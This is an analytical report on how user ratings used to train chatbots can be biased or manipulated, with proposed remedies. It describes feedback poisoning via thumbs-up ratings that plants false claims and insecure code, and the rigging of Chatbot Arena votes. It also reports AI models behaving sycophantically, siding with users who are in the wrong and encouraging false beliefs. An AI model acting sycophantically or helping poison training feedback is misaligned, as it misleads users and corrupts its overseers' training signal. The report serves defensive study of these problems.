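Herding is most concerning in forum votes, because it happens before an AI company collects the data. In *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) studied votes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. An answer with many early votes may get more votes later because of herding, or because it is good. To separate the two, they used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect later votes only by changing the early ones. They found that ordinary regression exaggerated the influence of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. It also understated the influence of an author's gold badges by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2, and that of an answer's position by a factor of up to 1.9. A developer who corrected only for early votes would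 therefore miss much of the bias. The method depends on assumptions that can't be fully tested with logs, but an experiment they cite also suggests that votes are biased. In that experiment, Reddit's scores were poor predictors of independent judgments on 400 pairs of images from the site.

A gallery that sorts shared characters by likes closely resembles the second music experiment, so it could well produce similar results. A model's brand may also influence ratings, though this is more speculative. A user who has heard that a model is the best available may forgive a vague answer, much as a voter may trust an author with a gold badge. Campaigns could affect ratings without a visible count. If a popular post complains that a chatbot has become lazy, thousands of people may look for laziness that week and press thumbs-down when they find it. Groups sometimes organise such campaigns, but they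 can also start without any organiser.

Companies also use language models as judges, and these can herd too. Hashemi and colleagues repeated the music experiment with 13 models, using 168,480 simulated participants and the titles and lyrics of 48 newly generated songs. Each participant picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. The researchers measured how far seeing counts moved recommendations away from those of participants who saw none. The average shift was about nine times the human figure when the songs appeared in random order, and about four times when they were ranked. The comparison is rough, since the people heard music and downloaded it. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level with ranked songs. A company can avoid the risk by not showing its AI judges any earlier scores.

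### Working conditions that annotators share

Paid annotators who never see one another's labels may still make the same errors, because they work for the same employer, on the same schedule, and read the same upsetting material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, call the resulting distortion *rater state bias*. They hypothesize that annotators under long strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. They propose a way to test this but report no data. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and they say direct evidence from people who compare chatbot answers is limited.

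They distinguish two effects that are easy to confuse. The first is a loss of precision. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and give one label each, and labels within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 labels are about as informative as 48 independent ones. The correlation is invented for the example because nobody has directly measured it among such annotators.

The second effect is a shift in the average, which remains even if the annotators are independent. Suppose strain affects 20% of labels and makes the annotator 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more soothing answer. An even split then becomes 53% to 47% in favor of the soothing answer. A reward model that fits this exactly will score that answer 0.12 points higher. If the penalty β for drifting from the original model is 0.1, the ideal policy after reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of that answer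 by exp(0.12 / 0.1), or about 3.3. More labels from the same workforce would make the company more confident in the wrong number, and testing the reward model on held-out labels from those annotators wouldn't reveal the error.

Companies rarely record how annotators feel, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for signs of it in the labels. An auditor can use timestamps to estimate how long someone has worked without a break, count the distressing prompts they have recently seen, and check whether their choices drift as either increases. If labels stay stable over time once the auditor accounts for topic, model version and changes to the instructions, the hypothesis loses support. The check seems worth doing even for someone who doubts the explanation about emotional support, because it would also detect fatigue or a misunderstood instruction.

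### Remedies and what they cost

The obvious remedy for visible counts is to hide them until the user has voted. Glenski and Weninger describe Wu and Huberman's comparison of a platform that did this with one that showed earlier ratings from the start. On the second platform, opinions tended to end up either neutral or in a polarised consensus. But hiding counts also removes information that helps people find good material. Dev and colleagues recommend hiding such signals or delaying the vote, but note that the effects need further study.

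Random order prevents early leaders from getting all the attention. In an experiment by Lerman and Hogg, also described by Glenski and Weninger, it produced the least biased ratings but could bore users with uninteresting posts. A company could limit this problem by showing a random order without counts to, say, 5% of visitors and training only on their ratings. It would then have a twentieth as many ratings. But if everyone else's ratings have a correlation of 0.01 with one another, they can never provide more information than 100 independent ratings, so using only the 5% is better whenever they give more than a few hundred ratings and don't herd.

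In Banerjee's model, people might all agree beforehand to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. Collecting ratings before displaying them follows directly from this. A gallery could keep the first 50 ratings of each character private and then publish the total. The drawbacks are that early visitors have to choose without guidance and new characters take longer to become popular.

Hiding the model's name is simple when annotators compare two answers, and has little downside unless they need to know what the product is for. The name cannot be hidden from ordinary users, who know which app they opened. Even when it is hidden, annotators may recognise a model by its style.

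None of these steps deals with the correlation caused by shared working conditions or a week of bad publicity, so the company also needs to measure it. It can send answers at random to groups of raters, divided by employer, region or week, and see how much the groups' averages differ. Suppose each group gives 1,000 ratings and about 60% are positive. If the ratings were independent, the groups' averages would have a standard deviation of about 1.55 percentage points. If the standard deviation is actually 5 points, the variance is about 10.4 times what independent ratings would produce. This ratio equals 1 + 999ρ, where ρ is the correlation between ratings in the same group, so ρ is about 0.009. At that correlation, even millions of ratings from one group would give only about as much information as 106 independent ones.

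Random assignment is essential, because otherwise a group that received better answers would look like a group with a shared bias. It is easy to arrange with paid annotators but not with the public, who rate answers to their own questions. The test also can't detect an error that every group shares, such as a taste for flattery, since that shifts all the averages in the same direction.

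## Limiting the influence of coordinated and malicious raters

Herding distorts ratings without anyone meaning it to. Other distortions are deliberate, and the best defence depends on who is rating and why.

| | Aim | Accounts | Traces in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolling | Amusement, or spoiling the product | Usually one per person | Ratings that are often plainly wrong, on many topics |
| Brigading | Raising or lowering one target, such as a character, a model or a topic | Many, mostly real | A burst of ratings in one direction |
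| Fake accounts | Making one person look like many | Tens to thousands, under one owner | New accounts with shared devices, phone numbers or timing |
| Feedback poisoning | Planting a behaviour or false claim in the trained model | Possibly just one | Repeated approval of the same odd claim, with no visible effect until the next training run |

These categories overlap, since someone can use fake accounts to brigade or to poison. Coordination isn't always dishonest. De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026), in *With a Little Help From My Friends*, mention "review bombing" on the games platform Steam, where players organise negative reviews after a controversy or to protest against a policy.

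### Why a large total doesn't dilute a small group

A few hundred malicious ratings can distort the training signal on a particular topic, because the company has few ratings on most topics. This can happen even when the company has a million ratings in total and the malicious ones barely change the overall average.

Suppose a million ratings include 100 honest ones about an obscure medicine, each from a different person. Then 100 accounts each rate two answers about it. Their 200 ratings are 0.02% of the total, but two thirds of the ratings on that medicine. If 20 of the 100 honest raters had approved of answers containing a certain false claim, approval rises from 20% to (20 + 200) / 300, or 73%. To raise approval from p to t against h honest ratings, a group needs m ratings, where

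m = h(t − p) / (1 − t)

Raising the average from 20% to 50% takes the group 60 ratings when the topic has 100 honest ones, and would take 6,000 if it had 10,000. The million doesn't appear in the formula. A median wouldn't help, because the group supplies more than half the ratings. Honest ratings also build up slowly. At the rate Meta AI users gave hearts, a topic needs about 100,000 messages to collect 100 of them.

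The example leaves out that a reward model also learns from ratings on related topics, so honest ratings of answers about other medicines may lower the score it gives the false claim. How much they help is hard to predict.

Experiments on recommender systems also show that small groups can have large effects. De Toni and colleagues studied a filter that uses "Not Interested" clicks to limit how much unwanted material people see. It sets one threshold for everyone, strict enough to keep the measured share of unwanted items below a target. Using data from the video platform Kuaishou, they simulated a group that pressed the button strategically. The measured share rose, and the filter became stricter for everyone. In the worst case, 40 users who reported at most 1% of the items they saw cut a standard measure of ranking quality by 20%. Honest users press the button so rarely that a few determined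 people can dominate the click data. But the group couldn't single out one kind of video to suppress.

ELLIS's *Applications of algorithmic collective action* describes a similar result for a music recommender. Groups controlling less than 0.01% of the training data got a song up to 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of examples needed to poison a language model hardly grows with the amount of clean data.

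### False claims planted with upvotes

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can write training examples, which ordinary users can't do. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested what an attacker could do with an ordinary account. The attacker can write prompts and rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but can't edit the model's answers or access the training data. The model must therefore produce a false statement before the attacker can give it a thumbs-up.

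The team, based at MIT, built a training set of 2,000 rated examples. They poisoned 10% of them and took the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. They then used KTO to train Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and tested it without any of the attacker's instructions. In a second version, the attacker could put chosen examples straight into the data, which gives an upper bound. On multiple-choice questions about invented entities, such as a fictional animal, the model chose the false statement this often:

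| | False statement chosen |
|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5% |
| Ratings alone, two variants | 51% and 65% |
| Direct access to the data | 97% |

The attacks didn't noticeably change the model's general ability. On a short test covering many school and university subjects, the model scored 63.2% before training and 62.9% after the attack with direct access, and it stayed at around 60% when the attacker used only ratings. A company that tested only for a loss of general ability would miss the attack.

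Hillel and colleagues also tested whether ordinary examples would dilute an attack, using false financial news. The model chose the false headline 34% of the time before the attack, and 73% of the time with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. The researchers suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, while the ordinary ones concern other things and do little to counteract them. The obscure medicine is similarly vulnerable because so few honest ratings address it.

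The multiple-choice results probably make the attack look stronger than it is. The questions had two options, so a model that had only become unsure would pick the false one half the time, which could explain the 51% result. In open-ended answers about the invented entities, the model mostly repeated what it had learned before the attack, even when 40% of 5,000 examples were poisoned. When 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, the false claim appeared in only 16% of open-ended answers.

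Insecure code was easier to plant. The standard attack put a known security flaw into 60% of the model's open-ended solutions, perhaps because the model could already write the flawed version and the attack only had to make it more likely. The reported effect on the invented entities was much smaller with DPO than with KTO, at 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones, although Hillel and colleagues call the two methods comparable.

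The experiments used only 7-billion-parameter models and left out the filters and separate reward models of a commercial system. A larger model's factual claims might be harder to change, or it might learn a planted claim from fewer examples. The number of ratings an attacker needs also depends on how the company samples its logs. If it trains on one rated answer in ten, an attacker needs about 2,000 ratings to get 200 into the data, which is feasible for someone with a few hundred accounts. The study is good evidence that ratings can change a model's factual claims as well as its tone, but it doesn't show how many ratings it would take to do this to ChatGPT.

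### Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website that ranks models by votes. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into Bradley-Terry scores. A high rank is valuable publicity. Arena also shares conversation data with developers who test unreleased models there, to help them improve those models.

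Leaderboards hide models' names to prevent partisan voting, but models are easy to recognise. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) identified a chosen model from simple word counts of its answers, with more than 95% accuracy for most of the models they tested. They then simulated an attacker who votes for a favourite model whenever it appears, adding these votes to about 1.7 million real ones.

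| Change in rank | Votes needed | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker has to submit so many prompts because the favourite appears in fewer than 2% of the pairs. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that the attacker can use the other pairs too. Each model's Bradley-Terry score depends on the other models' scores, so a vote between two other models can help the favourite, for instance by lowering a close rival's score. Under ideal conditions, 20,000 rigged votes raised a model by about ten places when the attacker used every pair, but by only four when the attacker used just the pairs that included it. Some smaller gains took only hundreds of votes.

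Both teams warned Arena and ran their attacks offline. Arena said in Huang and colleagues' paper that it knew of no attempt to rig the real leaderboard. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, the site lists a model only once it has 1,000 votes. In the simulations, the rankings of models with few votes were the easiest to change, so a newly listed model with only about 1,000 votes needs more protection than one with 70,000.

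### Making accounts costly

The first defence is to make accounts expensive to obtain and slow to use. Huang and colleagues write the cost of an attack as

cost = ⌈N / m⌉ · c_account + N · c_action + c_detector

Here N is the number of actions (prompts or votes), m is the number the site allows per account, c_account is the price of an account and c_action is the price of an action. The remaining term is the one-off cost of learning to recognise the favourite, an estimated $440. Without defences, an attacker can take every action from one account, and the $440 is almost the entire cost. Requiring a login raises c_account, a rate limit lowers m, and a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop bots) raises c_action.

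Many sites check new accounts by sending a code to a phone, but vendors sell ways to pass this check. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports that, over the year to July 2025, passing it for one fake account cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom. If Arena required a phone number and allowed 100 prompts per account, moving a model from fifth to first would take 2,060 accounts. The phone checks would cost about $540 at the American price and $10,200 at the Japanese one, and the attacker can usually choose the country. When the Cambridge researchers used these services to try to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large provider's service worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%.

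Requiring a login also takes away honest users' anonymity, and Huang and colleagues warn that this may change how people use the site. Someone asking about an illness or an abusive partner has a strong reason to stop rating. Phone checks can exclude people who share a phone. Huang and colleagues suggest basing the rate limit on ordinary use, such as the median user's number of queries, but a limit at the median would restrict up to half of honest users, including the most experienced.

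Unlike Arena, a chatbot company can let everyone chat while being stricter about which ratings it trains on. Using only paying subscribers' ratings would make fake accounts expensive, but it would also ignore everyone who can't afford a subscription.

### Capping each account's influence

A company can also limit how many ratings it counts from each account on a given topic. With a limit of one, the group rating the obscure medicine would supply 100 of 200 ratings instead of 200 of 300, and approval of the false claim would fall from 73% to 60%. The group can get around the limit by adding accounts.

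A cap can even help attackers when a few people supply most of the honest ratings. Suppose the 100 honest ratings are for answers in a small language and come from five speakers. A cap of one rating each leaves five honest ratings against the group's 100, so the group's share rises from 67% to 95%. The company can avoid this by applying the strict cap only to new accounts.

De Toni and colleagues propose calibrating the filter separately for each person, so that one user's reports no longer tighten it for everyone. In their tests, this reduced the harm from coordinated reporting. A chatbot company could treat ratings of tone and length this way, since users can have different settings. Separate calibration wouldn't work for facts, which should be the same for everyone, and people who rarely rate would benefit little from other users' feedback.

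### Weighting raters by their record

A fixed cap gives someone with years of reliable ratings no more influence than a stranger. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), Resnick and Sami describe the *influence limiter*, which lets influence grow with a rater's record. It works like this:

1. The system predicts how much a particular person, the target, will like an item.
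2. Another user rates the item, and the system records how far this moves the prediction.
3. The target later rates the item, which shows whether the move made the prediction better or worse.
4. The other user gains or loses credit accordingly. The system limits their next rating so that its possible harm never exceeds the good they have already done plus a small allowance, c/n.

An attacker with n fake accounts can therefore do at most c of total net damage, however few honest raters there are. Someone can build up a good record and then use it to submit false ratings, but they must first help the system almost as much as they later harm it.

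However, the system also ignores some useful information from new honest raters. The loss per rater grows with log(n/c), so if c is 1, preparing for a million fake accounts instead of a thousand roughly doubles it. Resnick and Sami also proved that this tradeoff is unavoidable, so a system that could withstand unlimited fake accounts would have to ignore every rater.

The guarantee covers only the immediate effect of each rating, so an attacker may still be able to mislead the system about later items. Ordinary chats also provide no data for step 3, since nobody else rates the tenant's letter. A company could instead pay reviewers to judge a random sample of the answers each person has rated, and give more weight to people whose ratings agree with the reviewers' judgments.

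In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2022) tried judging users by their records. They trained a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones using labels from simulated users, half of whom were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. Their filters compared each label with the prediction of a model trained on other parts of the data.

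| Treatment of the labels | Classifier's error rate |
|---|---|
| Keep everything | 31% |
| Drop labels that look wrong | 19% |
| Drop users with too many such labels, then the remaining labels that look wrong | 12% |
| Remove the trolls' data perfectly | 8% |

The error rate was 4% when all users were honest. On real messages that people sent to BlenderBot 3, judging each message alongside the user's other messages also identified bad messages more accurately than judging each one alone.

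None of the filters improved results against what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who submit only subtly offensive messages and always label them safe, and most filters made results worse. One likely reason is that honest users supplied no correctly labelled messages of this kind for the filters to compare them with. Malicious labels on an obscure topic could go undetected for the same reason. The filters also removed a lot of good data. In the main test, only 54% of the examples that the most accurate filter discarded were troll examples.

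Any score based on agreement also penalises people who are right when most others are wrong, and people whose needs are unusual. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* partly addresses this with a protocol that protects every group of honest users at once, including groups with incompatible tastes. But the protocol helps users decide whom to deal with, whereas a company that trains one model for everybody still has to choose between those groups' tastes.

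### Detecting coordinated clusters

Accounts that look innocent individually may stand out as a group, for example because they rate the same answers in the same hour. The tests on Arena data looked for a simpler sign, votes that differ from other people's. Huang and colleagues' test flags an account if an ordinary user would have less than a 1% chance of producing such an unusual voting record. It caught simulated attackers who voted at random when their favourite wasn't in the pair, but missed those who followed the public ranking instead. Publishing slightly inaccurate rankings helped catch these attackers, because their votes copied the errors. Adding more noise to the rankings caught more attackers but made the leaderboard less useful.

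Min and colleagues tried three defences. Suspending accounts that kept casting the same vote removed 80% of the gains from a crude strategy. A statistical test detected some attackers, but when they mixed in about 20% ordinary votes, its detection accuracy fell to 20% and their gains fell by less than 15%. The third defence discarded surprising votes. At its strictest setting, it removed any win by a model that earlier votes gave less than a 30% chance of winning, but the more efficient attacks still gained six or seven places.

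Discarding surprising votes also removes honest minority votes. If model A beats model B 75% of the time, a quarter of honest voters prefer B. This filter would discard all of their votes, and A would appear to win every time.

Even an accurate test will flag mostly honest people when attackers are rare. If 1,000 of a million raters are attackers, a test that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 900 attackers and 9,990 honest users. Many of those honest users will have unusual tastes.

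Raters can also coordinate for good reasons. If an update made a chatbot unusable with screen readers, blind users might discuss it on a forum and press thumbs-down on the same day. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) simulated fans of popular books who deliberately added niche titles to their shelves. People who wanted the niche books then got much better recommendations. A cluster detector could easily misclassify this kind of coordination as brigading.

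Paid crowds are harder to detect because they consist of real people. De Toni and colleagues cite research in which hiring 100 real users to boost a profile cost $0.80 to $3.00. When a suspicious burst of ratings appears, a company should keep those ratings out of training but not delete them automatically. Someone should first read a sample of the answers, because the complaints may be justified and point to a fault the company can fix.

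### Checking new claims before training

The final defence is to check what the ratings would teach the model. Before training, the company can look in highly rated answers for factual claims that the current model doesn't normally make, and check them against reliable sources. This takes much less work than checking every claim in the logs. In the MIT experiment, a reviewer would have found no reliable source for the invented animal. After training, the company can ask the new model about the topics with unusual ratings, since a general test of ability may not detect what the model learned from them.

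Attackers may also plant false sources. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) concerns this weakness in AI systems that research questions on the web. An automatic fact-checker that trusts forum posts could confirm a claim that the attacker posted there. Fact-checking misses poisoning that involves no factual claim, such as a preference for insecure code, so a company that trains on programming chats also needs to scan the rated code for known flaws.

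Honest raters are most at risk of losing influence when they know something that nobody has published yet. Patients may notice a side effect before any journal reports it, and a tenant may know that the council changed a rule last week. The company can hold back such claims until someone with the right expertise has reviewed them, without lowering the weight of the raters who approved them.

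## Checking whether highly rated answers are good answers

Honest users would still like some wrong answers even if a company removed every fake account, corrected for who rates and kept its raters independent. The *popularity-quality gap* is the difference between how well people rate an answer and how good it is by a separate standard. For a factual claim, that standard might be a reliable source. For a quarrel between friends, it might be the verdict of uninvolved people, and for a purchase, whether the product did what the buyer needed.

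### Measuring the gap

Comparing averages isn't enough. Imagine that experts review 1,000 answers that users have rated:

| | Users liked it | Users disliked it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts thought it good | 680 | 120 |
| Experts thought it bad | 120 | 80 |

Users liked 80% of the answers and the experts approved of 80%, so the averages show no gap. But users liked 60% of the bad answers, and 15% of the answers they liked were bad.

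To detect sycophancy, the company also has to look at what the user claimed, because agreeing with a user is right when the user is right. If a tenant correctly believes that the landlord must give notice before a visit, the chatbot should agree. If the tenant wrongly believes that a dripping tap entitles them to stop paying rent, it shouldn't. Reviewers can therefore record whether each user's claim was valid and whether the answer agreed with it. The company then compares the share of answers that users liked, with results such as these invented ones:

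| User's claim | Answer agrees | Answer challenges | Reward for agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 90% liked | 50% liked | +40 points |
| Invalid | 80% liked | 60% liked | +20 points |

If four in five claims are valid, the average reward for agreeing is 36 points. Most of that comes from cases where agreement was correct, so the average overstates how much users reward flattery. The sign of trouble is the 20-point reward for agreeing with invalid claims, which would be negative if users cared only about accuracy. With 400 answers in each cell, its margin of error is about 6 points. Reviewers may have to seek out invalid claims to find that many.

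The prompts behind each cell also differ. A chatbot may mostly challenge users who are already angry and would give low ratings anyway. Asking users to choose between two answers to the same prompt avoids this problem.

### When raters prefer agreement

In October 2026, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta ran the paired version of this test on three datasets of human choices, in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected, crowdworkers acted as users and picked the more helpful answer. Chatbot Arena's votes come from real users of the site. In Community Alignment, a project designed to study diverse values, annotators in five countries chose among four answers, which the Meta team split into pairs.

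A language model graded the answers in conversations where the user had made at least one claim. It labelled each claim as valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It then scored each answer's agreeableness from 0, for a strong challenge, to 6, for explicit validation. The team's main measure was

margin = P(preferred answer is more agreeable) − P(preferred answer is less agreeable)

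| Dataset | Margin | Preferred answer more agreeable | Less agreeable | Equal | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | 35.5% | 24.9% | 39.6% | 18,060 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | 28.4% | 19.8% | 51.8% | 12,759 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 69.8% | 32,891 |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset. When the two answers differed, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

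A common explanation of sycophancy is that raters want flattery and models learn to supply it. If so, the margin should be large for every kind of claim, including false ones. The results were more mixed:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
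| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement appears where agreement is appropriate. Among Arena users who seemed open to criticism, the margin in favor of agreement was +13.4 for valid claims and −3.5 for invalid ones. In HH-RLHF, the corresponding margins were +13.9 and +6.7.

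Raters also had a good reason to prefer agreeable answers on average, since some of the alternatives contradicted users who were right. In Arena, only the losing answer did this in 6.3% of pairs and only the winning answer in 2.2%, a difference of 4.1 points. Wrongful agreement was more common in winning answers, but by only 2.0 points. In HH-RLHF, the two differences were about equal.

The big exception is Arena's +23.4 on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as insisting that it was fine to read a partner's messages. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report only categories with more than 100 pairs. Even with only 100 pairs, the margin of error would be roughly 14 points, so the Arena figure would be clearly positive. Community Alignment's −2.3 could easily reflect no preference.

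One explanation for the difference is that raters may have been answering different questions. An Arena voter may pick the answer they like, while Community Alignment's annotators may have treated the choice as a judgment about values. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and countries, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the question. A company could test this by showing the same pairs of answers to two random groups of annotators. It would ask one group which answer they would like to receive, and the other which would be better for the person who asked.

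The problem also appears in Community Alignment. Its annotators in the United States preferred more validating answers to invalid factual claims by 10.1 points, although this comes from only 375 pairs, or about 125 choices. The same annotators preferred less validating answers to contested claims that users made about themselves, by 14.2 points.

The breakdown by type of claim also depends on a single grader. That grader matched the majority view of three of the authors on 92% of 299 test items. But when the team had two other language models grade the pairs from Arena and HH-RLHF, any two of the three graders agreed on which answer was more validating only 54% to 61% of the time. The overall margin was positive in all three datasets whichever grader the team used.

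Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on these choices, so they can't say how much sycophancy the choices cause. If most claims are valid, even careful raters will produce data in which the agreeing answer usually wins, and a reward model trained on that data may reward agreement with false claims too. Training can also amplify a small preference for agreement.

The same study found that pressure to agree can also come from grading rubrics written by a language model. The model's rubric for "social harmony", for example, rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained a small model on rubrics for 20 values that they had picked as likely to encourage sycophancy. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% when the rubrics favoured the opposite values. Rubrics for randomly chosen values sometimes raised this rate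 and sometimes lowered it.

Personal information had a larger effect. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles and questions were synthetic, so the effect is probably smaller in real use.

Given these results, a company that uses a language model judge as its separate standard should read the judge's rubric and avoid showing the judge a profile of the user. Otherwise, the judge may share the bias it is supposed to detect.

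### What Claude users liked

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They sampled over 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 and had language models look for what they call *disempowerment potential*, the possibility that the chatbot encourages false beliefs, makes moral judgments on the user's behalf, or takes over personal decisions, such as what to text a partner.

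For all three kinds, interactions with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than the overall average. The same pattern appeared in every subject area, so it can't be fully explained by risky conversations being about more pleasant topics.

Some conversations also showed signs that the harm had already happened. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values or accepted a moral judgment that wasn't really theirs, and these users often expressed regret. Ratings may therefore reflect a harm only once the user has noticed it.

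The method itself produces part of the contrast, because regret was one of the signs the classifier used. Someone who writes "I should have listened to my own intuition" is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The study also misses people who later regretted the advice but never returned to the conversation.

There are other reasons for caution. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. People looking for reassurance may give high ratings whatever answer they get. An answer that could do harm also isn't necessarily a bad one. A shy person, for example, may have good reason to be glad of a script for a difficult message.

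These results are compatible with Meta's, because a weak average preference for agreement can hide a strong one among a small group of users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a stronger preference for validation when users signalled that they didn't want to hear disagreement. In the riskiest conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, many users were actively seeking validation. In a separate sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations, 0.076% showed severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, so a random quality check of a few hundred answers would probably include none of them.

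Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model had learned the same preference. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, chose the best of these. Choosing from more answers selects more strongly for what the reward model scores highly, but the share of disempowering choices changed little.

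That reward model therefore did not strongly favor such answers, although it did little to discourage them. The test could have missed a slight preference because the prompts were synthetic and the grading model sometimes classified answers differently when they seemed equivalent.

### When flattering advice gets better ratings

Observational data can't establish that flattery caused the higher ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does by randomly assigning people to flattering or critical advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. The paper, published in *Science*, covers three experiments with 2,405 participants. Cheng and colleagues (2025) had reported two of those experiments, with 1,604 participants, in a preprint.

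In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had decided that the person who posted was in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either supported them or agreed with Reddit. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or critical.

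| Effect of the sycophantic version | First imagined-conflict experiment | Second imagined-conflict experiment | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, perceived quality rose by 0.46 points on a seven-point scale, while willingness to repair the relationship fell by 0.49. Participants were also more inclined to use the sycophantic chatbot again, so the problem wouldn't show up in return visits. Asking users whether the advice was fair might not help either, because many called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair".

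This is good evidence that flattery can raise ratings while making advice worse, at least in the imagined conflicts, where there was an outside verdict on who was in the wrong. Those verdicts came from Reddit, which has its own norms, but the team got similar results on how often AI models side with users when it used crowdworkers' judgments instead. In the live chat, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also had no neutral condition, so part of the difference in ratings may reflect dislike of criticism. All the participants lived in the United States, and the researchers measured what they intended to do but didn't follow up on what they did.

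Like Arena's +23.4 result, the imagined conflicts involve claims from people who are wrong about how they treated someone. Based on the two studies, a company should trust ratings least when the subject is personal conflict.

### Separating style from substance

People may also prefer an answer because it is long, neatly formatted or cheerful. LMSYS, the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, investigated this after GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high and Claude surprisingly low. *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the ranking changed once LMSYS controlled for length and markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold text.

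*Style control* works by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r_A − r_B + γ · d )

Here r_A and r_B are the models' scores, d is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is the effect of style on votes. The site estimates γ and the scores together from the votes. For length, d can be A's length minus B's, divided by the sum of the two. If A writes 600 words and B writes 200, d is 0.5. With a γ of 0.5, A would win 56% of the time even if the models had equal scores. The adjusted ranking leaves out this advantage.

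In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) added the number of emojis and how positive each answer sounds to style control. They warn that the analysis is observational and that a positive tone may go along with real quality. Length may too, because a longer answer may contain something useful that the shorter one left out. Style control would then remove some of the credit the better answer deserves. A cleaner test is to rewrite the same answer in two styles and see which people prefer.

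The dispute over Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 made the problem widely known. Meta advertised a score that put the model second on Arena, but the score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version Meta released. Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. The released version ranked around 32nd when it joined the leaderboard. Since both were versions of the same model, much of the difference probably came from writing style rather than knowledge.

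Companies can also look for a popular style by testing several versions of a model. The software developer Simon Willison quotes researchers who learned that a few companies were privately testing multiple variants on Arena. If a company publishes only its best result, it benefits from luck in the ratings as well as from the model's style.

Controlling for style doesn't remove sycophancy, because a dry, brief answer can still flatter the user. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the warmth of a reply separately from whether it took the participant's side. Participants rated replies that took their side as higher quality, but warmth had no significant effect on their quality ratings.

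### Asking people who aren't involved

One remedy is to have someone other than the user judge the answer. Cheng and colleagues' work indirectly supports this. They gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts about conflicts. Reddit users with no stake in these conflicts had judged each poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

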